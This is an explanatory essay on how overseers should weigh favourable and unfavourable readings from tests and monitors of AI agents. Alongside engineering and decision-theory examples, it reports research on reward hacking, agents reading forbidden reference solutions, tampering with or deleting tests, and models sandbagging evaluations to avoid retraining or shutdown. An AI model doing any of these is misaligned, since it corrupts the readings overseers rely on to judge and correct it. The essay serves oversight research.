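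If no second source exists, the agent can avoid chasing the highest reading. *Quantilisation*, an idea of the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among all options whose reading is above some threshold. If sound options far outnumber corrupt ones, the choice will probably be sound. When good states are common and the agent can stay in any state it likes, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret to

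$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

where *N* is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had a reading of 1 but a true reward of 0, while the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning method called Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. With only one goal tile, the same agent averaged 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this only to 0.38. The method needs many good options to choose among. It also ignores the difference between good news and spectacular news, which would have sacrificed few points in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning.

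### The best reading is usually too good

In that grid, one tile in 25 was corrupt, yet Q-learning spent almost all its time there because that tile gave the highest reading. Selecting for high readings also selects for errors that make readings too high. This gives an overseer one reason to assume that an agent's good readings are more likely to be too high than too low, even if nobody tampers with the sensor and its errors are equally likely to be high or low.

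Suppose a developer runs ten attempts at a task and keeps the one with the highest score. The attempts differ in true quality, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The scoring adds random noise, also with a variance of 1, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.2. Its expected true quality follows from the usual formula for separating signal from noise:

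$$E[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}]=\frac{1}{1+1}\times\text{score}$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.1. A developer who takes the score at face value will overestimate the winner's quality by 1.1 on average, even though the scoring favours no attempt. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the *optimizer's curse*.

The correction halves every score, including the negative ones, so the worst attempt, which scored about −2.2, probably has a quality of only about −1.1. A developer who marked down the winner but took the other scores at face value would underrate the worst attempts. The scores should be halved no matter how many attempts there were. With 100 attempts, the winner would score about 3.5 and be worth about 1.8. A developer who has already halved the scores has no reason to be more suspicious of this attempt just because it won.

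If all scores are equally noisy, halving them leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change if some scores are noisier than others. An attempt that scores 2.0 on this test has an expected quality of 1.0, while one that scores 1.5 on a test with a quarter of the noise variance has an expected quality of 1.2. So selection is a reason to pull unreliable readings towards the average, whether they are high or low. In practice, this adjustment affects good news more because overseers select and act on good news.

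The halving depends on knowing how much noise there is and on the errors following a bell curve. It would be far too small a correction for the reading in the shower. Rare, large errors need other tools, such as the robust averages discussed in a later section.

Training an agent on rewards is selection repeated many times, and it can go wrong even if every sensor is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with one reward for correct answers and another for an extra quality, such as brevity. When they simply added the two, the total reward rose while correctness collapsed. A model asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21 learned to reply with just "1", although the remainder is 4. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that the same failure occurs under any rule that treats the two rewards alike if the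 extra one is easier to earn.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to give one sensor priority, so that the model gets credit for brevity only if its answer is also correct. With this rule, Qwen3-4B found a correct answer within four tries 58% of the time, compared with 22% when the rewards were added together. To decide which sensor deserves priority, they train the model briefly on each one alone and pick the one that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that large changes are a sign of shortcuts. This test picked correctness in every setting they evaluated. An overseer with several favourable readings could similarly give little weight to the ones that are easy to obtain without doing the task.

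### When good readings pay

A second reason to assume a direction of error is the agent's incentive. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built datasets for detecting tampering and scored detectors only on cases in which every measurement was favourable. They argued that an AI system trained to produce favourable measurements has a reason to fake them. They also argued that failing to reward correct code that looks wrong is less serious, since it just encourages correct code that also looks correct. Only the first argument is a reason to believe good news less, because the second is about how serious different mistakes are.

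We can calculate how much less with the lenient test suite from the previous section, which passes 95% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. Suppose the agent turns a share *t* of failing results into passes, whether the work is good or bad. With *p* and *a* again standing for the rates of false passes and false alarms, the two factors become

$$\text{pass: }\frac{(1-a)+a\,t}{p+(1-p)\,t}\qquad\qquad\text{failure: }\frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{a\,(1-t)}=\frac{1-p}{a}$$

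| Share of failing results the agent turns into passes | A pass multiplies the odds of good work by | A failure divides them by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.2 | 14 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 14 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 14 |

The factor for a failure does not change, because tampering removes the same share of failures from good and bad work. If the developer starts at even odds and the agent overwrites 20% of failures, a pass raises the probability of good work to 69% instead of 76%. This is the clearest case for treating good and bad news unequally, and the right discount for a pass depends on *t*.

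*t* varies widely with the situation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder containing the reference solution and grading tests in each of 89 programming tasks, with a note that agents should not explore it. File watchers recorded every access. With no warning in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 in 44.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general request to avoid unintended shortcuts lowered the first two rates to 15.9% and 25.0%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt explicitly banned reading the folder, GPT-5.6-sol never did so, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks. The paper describes all these rates as lower bounds because the watchers could detect only the planted shortcuts.

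Once the agent has opened the folder, a pass is no longer evidence that it can solve such a problem. The code can still be good, since a copied reference solution works. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it, so the user knew how to interpret the pass.

Roth and colleagues got very different results on two other benchmarks. ImpossibleBench has tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by ignoring what the user asked for. Four leading models did so in 78% to 100% of cases. On EvilGenie, the same models took shortcuts in at most 2% of cases. Agents also opened the planted folder more often on harder tasks, so an overseer should discount passes most on tasks that the agent would have trouble completing honestly. Roth and colleagues also cite reports, including some from July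 2026, of agents breaking into the systems that were evaluating them.

### Looking for signs of tampering

An overseer who can tell tampered passes from real ones does not need to discount them all. In the 2023 benchmarks, a detector gets a trusted group of examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted group, where some do not and the detector is never told which. The simplest of the four datasets consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" change the vault, and three measurements then check its contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In a faked success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector rewrites the other two checks so that they pass. The other three datasets contain stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits, texts edited according to complicated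 rules, and programs that pass their listed tests but may still be wrong.

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its internal activity. One method used failed tampering attempts, in which an agent fools, say, two sensors out of three and the readings disagree. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise these disagreements and applied it to cases where all the readings were favourable. On the diamond dataset, it scored a real success higher than a faked one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method, which looked for examples unlike the trusted ones, reached 91%. On the programs with listed tests, no method beat the simplest baselines. The researchers had also written the tampering into the data themselves, so no agent had been trained to evade the detectors.

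The next results were mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors based on models' internal activity that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) asked language models to find cheating in 517 records of coding work. The best, GPT-5.2, detected 63% when it could compare several records and 45% when it judged each one separately.

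*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much better result. Its dataset contains 173,561 runs in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote programs and sometimes cheated, for instance by rewriting the tests. The detector combines the model's internal activity with simple features of the finished files. Given an honest run and a cheating run on the same problem, it rates the cheating run as more suspicious 99.7% of the time. The researchers also used a version of the detector as a penalty in training, a step the 2023 study had left for later. The share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed.

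These runs came from prompts that invited cheating, one of which included an instruction to get a passing result "by any means necessary". Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of runs contained a shortcut. At that rate, more than half of a detector's alarms would be false even if it caught 95% of shortcuts and flagged just 1% of honest runs. An overseer would therefore have to inspect a flagged run before concluding that the agent had cheated.

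Researchers disagree about whether to look for tampering in failed work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, on the grounds that a failed solution has neither solved the task nor exploited the tests. Jiang and colleagues count attempts whether or not they work. When they checked failed runs that their first screening had skipped, they found thousands more cases, many with emptied test files. Looking only at passes makes sense for estimating what share of them are false, but an overseer also wants to know how the agent tends to behave. If a run fails after the agent has deleted a test, the failure is accurate news about that run, and the deletion is a reason to trust the same agent's passes less.

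### When looking worse pays

Sometimes people have an incentive to make a sensor's readings look bad. In some of the stories in the 2023 benchmarks, outsiders try to make it seem that the AI system missed its profit target. If a competitor or saboteur has access to the sensor, bad news may be false.

The agent may also gain from a poor result. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during an evaluation. It matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A low score on such a test is good news because it indicates safety, so sandbagging produces a false pass, as tampering with a test suite does. The overseer is still right to discount good news, but a rule that treated *high* scores as the suspicious ones would fail here.

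In other cases, the overseer should discount the bad news. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 research showing that leading models can underperform when a prompt leads them to believe that high ability will bring retraining or shutdown. If the test measures something the overseer wants, such as skill at arithmetic, this underperformance causes a false alarm. Suppose an agent turns 20% of the lenient suite's passes into failures. By the same reasoning as before, a pass still multiplies the odds by 3.2, but a failure now divides them by 3.2 instead of 14. The overseer must therefore work out which reading benefits the agent before deciding which one to discount.

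A model's ability to lower a reading also differs between tasks. In the same 2026 study, models writing code sometimes stated in their reasoning that they would underperform but then produced correct code.

Detecting sandbagging is hard because the overseer has to compare a score with an ability that nobody has measured. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this comparison by telling a model that it has answered ten questions correctly and will lose certain abilities if it answers more. It counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if another model reads the reasoning and classifies the mistake as deliberate, so the method works only when the reasoning is available.

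Another approach comes from clinical tests for patients who fake an impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to 100 two-choice questions will get about 50 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 30 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform, but the models favoured certain positions in the list rather than avoiding the correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that one model, Llama-3-8B, gave option E or F in 58% of its answers. A model that picks answers by position can score at chance level, like one that knows nothing, so the score alone would not show that it was underperforming deliberately.

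In the most thorough test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, it had identified one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. The red team had given some of the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, that looked suspicious but did not affect their scores. Knowing that low scores might be false did not help the blue team find out which ones were.

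Training worked better. When the team trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question, every hidden ability returned in full. But some honest models also improved, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging, and the team's final tally was only two out of five. These results come from ten models, including five in a practice round, and abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless recommend such training before an evaluation. It suits an overseer who needs to know what a model can do, because the score after training measures that whether or not the earlier score was deliberately low.

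## When missing trouble costs more than a false alarm

An overseer who knows a sensor's error rates exactly and has ruled out tampering may still want to inspect work that has passed every test, because an undetected fault could do far more damage than an unnecessary inspection. The size of that potential damage affects whether the overseer should inspect the work, but not how likely they should think a fault is.

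### The threshold for intervening

Let *r* be the probability of trouble once the reading is in, *M* the cost of missing trouble, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the work costs *rM* on average. Intervening costs (1 − *r*)*F*, because it is a mistake only if the work was good. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

$$rM>(1-r)F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a rule for how likely trouble must be before a program that sorts cases into two classes should raise an alarm. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 50% if they are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

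Suppose the developer's coding agent has changed a payment system, where a missed fault would cost 99 times as much as a needless inspection. Only 5% of the agent's changes of this kind contain a serious fault. The developer runs the lenient test suite from the earlier sections, which passes 95% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. The costs below are in units of one needless inspection.

| Test result | Probability of a fault | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of inspecting |
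| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet run | 5% | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| Pass | 1.6% | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| Failure | 42% | 42 | 0.58 |

A pass cuts the risk by two thirds, to 1.6%, but the developer should still inspect because that is above the 1% threshold. The developer has updated on the pass exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and would have used the same rule after a failure, though a colleague may see the inspection as a refusal to believe good news.

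In this example, the test cannot change the decision, since the risk is above 1% whatever the result. For a pass to make inspection unnecessary, it would have to multiply the odds that the work is good by at least 5.2. A pass from the lenient suite multiplies them by only 3.2. If the developer halved the suite's false passes to 15%, the factor would rise to 6.3 and the risk after a pass would fall to 0.8%, low enough to accept the change. Good news therefore has to meet a higher standard when missing trouble is worse than a false alarm, and an overseer can respond by improving the sensor. Biologists find a similar trade-off in models of how animals detect predators. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) finds that animals can develop better senses when doing so takes fewer resources. Better senses make errors rarer and reduce the need for a bias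 against the more harmful ones. Real animals often combine good senses with such a bias. Herbivores on the African savanna have keen senses, but how readily each species prepares to flee depends on how vulnerable it is.

The developer doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. After a pass, the odds that the work is good are about 60 to 1, so inspection is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who can't say whether it is 200 or 2,000 times as bad can still make the right choice, which is to inspect. After a failure, the odds that the work is good are only 1.4 to 1, so inspection is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad.

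The calculation assumes that an inspection would find the fault. If it caught only 60% of faults, it would prevent a loss of 59 units instead of 99, and the threshold would rise to almost 1.7%, just above the risk that remains after a pass. The developer should then accept the change or find a better way to inspect it.

### Counting the same caution twice

Now suppose the agent has changed a less critical system, where a miss costs 49 times as much as a needless inspection. The threshold is 2% and the risk after a pass is 1.6%, so the developer should accept the change if it passes. But suppose the developer is also somewhat suspicious of passing tests when the stakes are high, and lets a pass multiply the odds that the change is sound by 2 instead of 3.2. The estimated risk is then 2.6%, and the developer inspects. On average, the inspection costs 0.98 units and prevents a loss of only 0.80.

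The developer has counted the cost of a miss twice, once in the threshold and once in the estimate. Inspection is worthwhile when the odds that the work is good are below *M*/*F*, so dividing those odds by 1.6 has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the cost ratio by 1.6. The developer settled on a ratio of 49 but is acting as if a miss cost 78 times as much as a false alarm. If 78 is closer to the truth, it should replace 49 in the threshold, where colleagues can see and debate it. The habit is hard to notice because it doesn't always change the decision. With the payment system, for example, inspection was the right choice anyway. When a tester, a reviewer and a manager each add a hidden margin like this, the margins accumulate.

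People can be cautious and still hold accurate beliefs. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) show this in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* with a bet that offers a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing one dollar. Anyone should take it, even knowing that they will probably lose the dollar. Someone who sees a long, dark, thin object on a forest path should likewise tread carefully, even if it is probably a stick and not a snake.

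In Efferson and colleagues' model, unequal costs lower the degree of belief a person needs before acting, whether or not that belief is accurate. Overestimating the danger makes the person even more likely to act. In a matching experiment, the researchers varied the costs and tried to trigger a bias toward seeing hidden agents at work. Unequal costs changed what people chose, but the attempt to trigger the bias had no detectable effect. The trigger may have been too weak. Still, the results suggest that people can respond directly to the stakes, at least when an experimenter tells them the stakes.

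### The case for a simple rule of distrust

Few organisations have the numbers needed to set the threshold. A manager who asks a software team how much an undetected fault would cost may get no answer, or a different one from each person. The team may also not know how often its tests pass bad work. Without these numbers, advice to estimate first and weigh the costs afterwards is of little use, and a habit of distrusting good news may produce better decisions.

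*Error management theory*, a theory in evolutionary psychology about why minds might be biased, supports this reply. *The Evolution of Error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) argues that when one kind of error is worse than the other, a bias can improve decisions by leading people to make the less serious error more often and the worse one less often. McKay and Efferson point out that this argument assumes limits on the capacity to form Bayesian beliefs. A mind without such limits could keep its beliefs accurate and adjust only its threshold for acting. Organisations plainly have such limits.

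Suppose a team thinks that its test suite passes 10% of bad changes to the payment system, when the true figure is 30%. The team calculates that a change that passes has a 0.55% risk of being bad, so it accepts the change. The real risk is 1.6%, and each acceptance loses 0.64 units more on average than an inspection would. The simple rule "always inspect changes to the payment system" avoids this loss. If the suite is as good as the team believes, the rule wastes 0.45 units per change. The rule is therefore better if there is more than about a 40% chance that the team has overrated its tests this badly. That is plausible because false passes stay hidden until something breaks. The rule also holds up better under pressure. Near a deadline, a team can easily talk itself into estimating the risk at 0.9% instead of 1.6%, while an exception to the rule is at least visible.

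But these arguments support a rule about what to do. The team can inspect every change to the payment system and still record a 1.6% risk for a change that passes its tests. If managers instead teach the staff that passing tests mean little, the staff will be just as cautious with low-stakes work, such as a throwaway prototype. The team also has to revise the rule as agents and tests improve, so someone still has to measure the error rates.

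### Equipment that fails towards safety

Safety engineers build rules of this kind into equipment. On many railways, a small electric current runs through the rails and keeps the signal behind a section of track green. A train in the section diverts the current, which turns the signal red. A dead battery or a broken wire also stops the current and turns the signal red. This is *fail-safe design*, in which a system's likely faults put it into a safe state. A sensor fault then causes a false alarm and a delay instead of a false pass and a collision.

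An overseer can apply the same idea to a monitor that watches an AI agent. If the monitor sends a message only when it detects trouble, the overseer can't tell whether silence means that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor has crashed. The overseer can instead let the agent continue only while the monitor keeps sending an "all clear", so that a crash stops the agent. Similarly, a test system can count runs that never finished as failures instead of leaving them out. Both choices will produce more false alarms, as does counting a mathematics checker's missing verdicts as wrong answers.

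Engineers distinguish two ways a protective system can fail. A *spurious trip* is a shutdown when nothing is wrong. It interrupts production, and staff learn to ignore alarms if it happens often, but everyone knows it has happened. A *dangerous undetected fault* leaves the system unable to respond to trouble, with no sign of the fault until trouble comes.

The remedy is to test the protection itself. Suppose a pressure sensor fails silently about once in ten years. If engineers test it once a year, a fault lasts six months on average before they find it, so the sensor is broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.4%. Until a test finds the fault, the sensor's readings look normal, but its good news is worthless. Engineers can check a test suite or a monitor the same way, by occasionally feeding it a known fault and seeing whether it reacts.

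### Letting sensors vote

Engineers can also install several sensors and decide how many must indicate trouble before the system intervenes. In a *one-of-two* arrangement, either sensor is enough. *Two-of-two* requires both, and *two-of-three* requires any two of the three.

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real trouble and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, and that the errors are independent. A one-of-two system, which raises an alarm if either sensor does, misses trouble only if both sensors miss it, so it misses 0.01% of real trouble (1% × 1%). But it raises a false alarm in 1.99% of safe cases (1 − 0.99²). A two-of-two system, which raises an alarm only if both sensors do, misses 1.99% of real trouble and raises a false alarm in 0.01% of safe cases. A two-of-three system fails only if at least two sensors make the same error, so both of its error rates are about 0.03% (3 × 0.01²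 × 0.99 + 0.01³).

The last two columns of the table cover the case where the sensors' errors are not independent, because a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all the sensors together, such as a power failure or a design flaw.

| Arrangement | Missed trouble, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed trouble, some shared faults | False alarms, some shared faults |
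| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Two-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The best arrangement depends on the costs. For the payment system, with faults in 5% of changes and a miss 99 times as costly as a false alarm, one such sensor's mistakes would cost 59 units per 1,000 changes. If errors are independent, adding a second sensor lowers this to 19 units under one-of-two voting but raises it to 99 under two-of-two, where the overseer waits for both sensors to indicate trouble. Two-of-three does best, at just under 2 units, but needs a third sensor.

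Shared faults remove much of this advantage. With them, the one-of-two system misses trouble 11 times as often, and the two-of-three system 4 times as often. In this example, a shared fault causes a miss in 0.1% of cases, and adding more sensors of the same kind can't reduce the miss rate below that.

For AI agents, the shared portion may be much larger than a tenth, as the blind spots common to model judges suggest. An agent that can alter every sensor is itself a shared fault, since it can make them all report good news at once. An overseer therefore gains more from adding a sensor that works differently, or one the agent cannot reach, than from duplicating an existing sensor.

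### Three Mile Island: a command mistaken for a result

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Its designers were therefore worried about this exact failure, yet they gave the operators a sensor that couldn't detect it.

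Once the system had sent the command, the light looked the same whether or not the valve had closed, so as evidence of the valve's position it had a likelihood ratio of 1. Many of the false reports from AI agents have the same structure. For example, the agent that reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong place had carried out a command, but the user wanted to know about the command's result.

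If the operators had distrusted the good news, they could have stopped the leak sooner by closing a second valve in the same pipe, as they eventually did. Even if the relief valve had been shut, closing the second one would have done far less harm than a damaged core.

### The 737 MAX: automatic action on false bad news

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down.

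The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Final Committee Report*, 2020). On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS pushed it down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people.

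The false reading was *bad* news, and the software acted on it at once. Each time the pilots corrected the tail with an electric switch and released the switch, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), an alert for sensor disagreement worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensors differed by about 21 degrees, and nothing in the cockpit showed the difference.

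The same aircraft had survived this fault the day before. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, according to the House Committee, and the crew used two switches to disable the motor that moved the tail. The aircraft could fly safely without MCAS, but its designers had relied on pilots to stop it themselves while several misleading warnings were going off. The House Committee lists faulty assumptions about pilots' response times among the causes of the crashes.

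Boeing's corrected software compares the two sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The threshold had to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the aircraft while still excluding a faulty reading. In effect, Boeing moved from a single sensor to a form of two-of-two voting, which sharply reduces false alarms but causes more misses. If the sensors disagree while the nose really is too high, MCAS stays off. This trade makes sense when losing MCAS for the rest of a flight is much less dangerous than an unwanted dive.

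The new software also makes a false alarm less harmful. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it must stop while the pilots can still raise the nose with the control column alone. The FAA required that pilots be able to control the aircraft with basic techniques if MCAS activates by mistake. An overseer of an AI agent can likewise limit automatic responses, for instance by letting a monitor pause the agent but not delete its work.

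### The 1983 missile warning: when caution could have been the catastrophe

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Four more reports followed. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

*Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal and Cournoyer, 2022), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, relies mainly on interviews that Petrov later gave, because the records were secret. Readings from other satellites in the system matched the warning, and the computer gave it the highest grade of reliability. But bad weather prevented a visual check, and radar did not confirm the warning. Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real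 at 50/50. Later assessments traced the warning to sunlight reflecting on the satellites' infrared sensors.

Much of Petrov's reasoning was about whether a real attack would produce the reading he saw. A surprise nuclear attack would probably involve many more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. The warning's top reliability grade also made him suspicious, because he doubted that the system could produce it under those conditions. Chatham House notes that 12 of the system's satellites had already failed. The agreement among the satellites was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they belonged to the same system and could share a fault, so radar would have been a more independent check.

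Even so, 50% is a very high probability of nuclear attack. An officer who treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm would have reported an attack at a probability of 1%. But confirming a false warning could have led Soviet leaders to launch missiles and start a nuclear war. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the same formula gives a threshold of 90%.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Other people would have had to decide whether to launch, and some accounts suggest that the warnings reached the general staff automatically. Soviet policy at the time was probably to retaliate only once an attack was under way, not on a warning alone, which made waiting for better evidence less risky. A policy of launching on warning would have left less time for checks, or none, in a window that was already only 8 to 15 minutes.

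Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had acted on mistaken bad news. Their radar operators had been tracking an American spy plane and confused it with a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace. The pilot sent to intercept the airliner reported flashing lights, which might have suggested a civilian aircraft, but officers on the ground still gave the order to fire. All 269 people on board died. The United States also had false alarms. Chatham House lists one in 1979, when someone mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and one in 1980 caused by a faulty computer chip.

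### Caution needs a safe state

The usual argument for distrusting good news assumes that there is a safe way to respond to bad news. At Three Mile Island, the operators could close the second valve. On the 737 MAX, the safe response was to switch off the automation, but its designers had treated pushing the nose down again as the cautious response. When the Soviet missile warning came in 1983, confirming it offered no safe response. An overseer should therefore ask what would happen if an alarm were false before deciding how readily to act on it.

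An AI agent that edits a separate copy of a program can be stopped safely because the developer can discard the copy, but stopping an agent halfway through converting a live database may do damage. Suppose stopping it would leave the data in a mixture of two formats that takes 20 hours to repair, while a fault would take 5 hours to fix after the conversion. The developer should then stop the agent only if the probability of a fault exceeds 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. If a check as lenient as the test suite now fails, that probability rises from 5% to 42%, so the developer should let the agent finish.

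A developer who takes a snapshot of the database beforehand can stop the agent and restore the old version in half an hour. The threshold falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or 9%, so the same failed check becomes a good reason to stop.

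## When nobody knows how reliable the sensor is

In the earlier examples, someone had measured the test suite's error rates or could at least put odds on them. A new monitor, or a test suite that an agent wrote this morning, has no such record. The overseer may know only that the sensor passes somewhere between 10% and 60% of bad work, with no reason to think one rate more likely than another. Some economists argue that it is then reasonable to give bad news more weight than good news, even if the sensor errs equally in both directions.

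### A range instead of a number

Suppose a new test suite fails 5% of good changes and passes somewhere between 10% and 60% of bad ones. A developer who starts with even odds that a change is good can work out how likely it is to be good after a pass or a fail, using different values from that range.

| Rate of false passes | Probability of good work after a pass | Probability of good work after a failure |
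| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 35% | 73% | 7% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |

A failure means much the same thing throughout the range, but a pass could be strong evidence or weak evidence.

A Bayesian would assign a probability to each possible error rate and take the weighted average. If 10% and 60% are equally likely, the average is 35%, and the developer should treat a pass as if the rate were known to be 35%. So uncertainty about the error rate is no reason to discount a single reading further. The alternative approach assumes that the developer has no basis for "equally likely" or any other weights. Economists call this *ambiguity*, meaning that a person has a range of probabilities and isn't confident enough to settle on one.

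Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule for such cases. The person works out how well each action would do on average under every probability in the range, and values the action by the lowest result:

$$\text{value of an action}=\min_{P\in C}E_P[u]$$

Here *C* is the set of probability assignments the person takes seriously, *u* measures how good an outcome is, and *E* is the average under *P*. The person then picks the action with the highest value.

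Suppose an inspection takes one hour, and a fault that the developer misses adds three hours more work than one found by inspection. After a pass, a developer who accepts the change will lose 0.3 hours on average if the rate of false passes is 10%, and 1.2 hours if it is 60%. A developer who plans for the worst case inspects, because one hour is less than 1.2. One who averages the two rates expects to lose only 0.8 hours by accepting, and accepts. After a failure, both inspect, because they would lose at least 2.7 hours on average by accepting.

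The rule fits a well-known pattern in how people bet. *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing* (Epstein and Schneider, 2004) illustrates it with two urns of four balls each. The first holds two black and two white balls. The second holds at least one of each colour, and nothing else is known about it. People tend to prefer the first urn whether they are betting on black or on white. The worst-case rule explains this, because either colour's chance in the second urn could be as low as one quarter. No single probability explains it, because black and white can't both have a chance below one half. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on makes the chance of winning one half, whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule partly from the condition that people like hedges of this kind.

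### An urn with an unknown amount of noise

The unknown quantity in those urns is the thing people bet on, whereas an overseer doesn't know how much a sensor reading reveals. Epstein and Schneider built a second example for this kind of uncertainty.

Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a "coin ball" into an urn, black for heads and white for tails. The urn also contains other balls, half of them black and half white. A player draws one ball at random, looks at its colour, and then bets on the colour of the coin ball. For an overseer, the coin ball corresponds to whether the work is good, the draw to the sensor's reading, and the other balls to noise. If there are *n* other balls and the player draws a black one, the probability that the coin ball is black is

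$$\frac{n/2+1}{n+1}$$

One urn has four other balls, so the probability is 3/5. The ambiguous urn has either two or six, and the player doesn't know which. The probability is 2/3 with two, which makes the draw fairly informative, and 4/7 with six.

| Bet after drawing black | Known urn | Ambiguous urn | Worst case in the ambiguous urn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin ball is black | 3/5 (0.60) | 4/7 to 2/3 | 4/7 (0.57) |
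| Coin ball is white | 2/5 (0.40) | 1/3 to 3/7 | 1/3 (0.33) |

A player who assumes the worst case prefers the known urn for both bets. The player treats the draw as weak evidence when the bet is on black and the draw is good news, as if there were six other balls, but as strong evidence when the bet is on white and the same draw is bad news, as if there were two. Before the draw, the player had no reason to prefer either urn, because every bet was on a fair coin and the ambiguity affects only how the player interprets the draw.

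### Good news for one action is bad news for another

The effect is larger with a sensor that gives a score. Suppose the quality of an agent's work has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the sensor adds noise with a variance between 0.25 and 4. As in the earlier example of the best of ten attempts, the overseer should multiply the score by 1/(1 + noise variance). This weight is 0.8 if the noise variance is 0.25 and 0.2 if it is 4.

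| Score | Possible estimates | Worst case for accepting the work | Worst case for discarding the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
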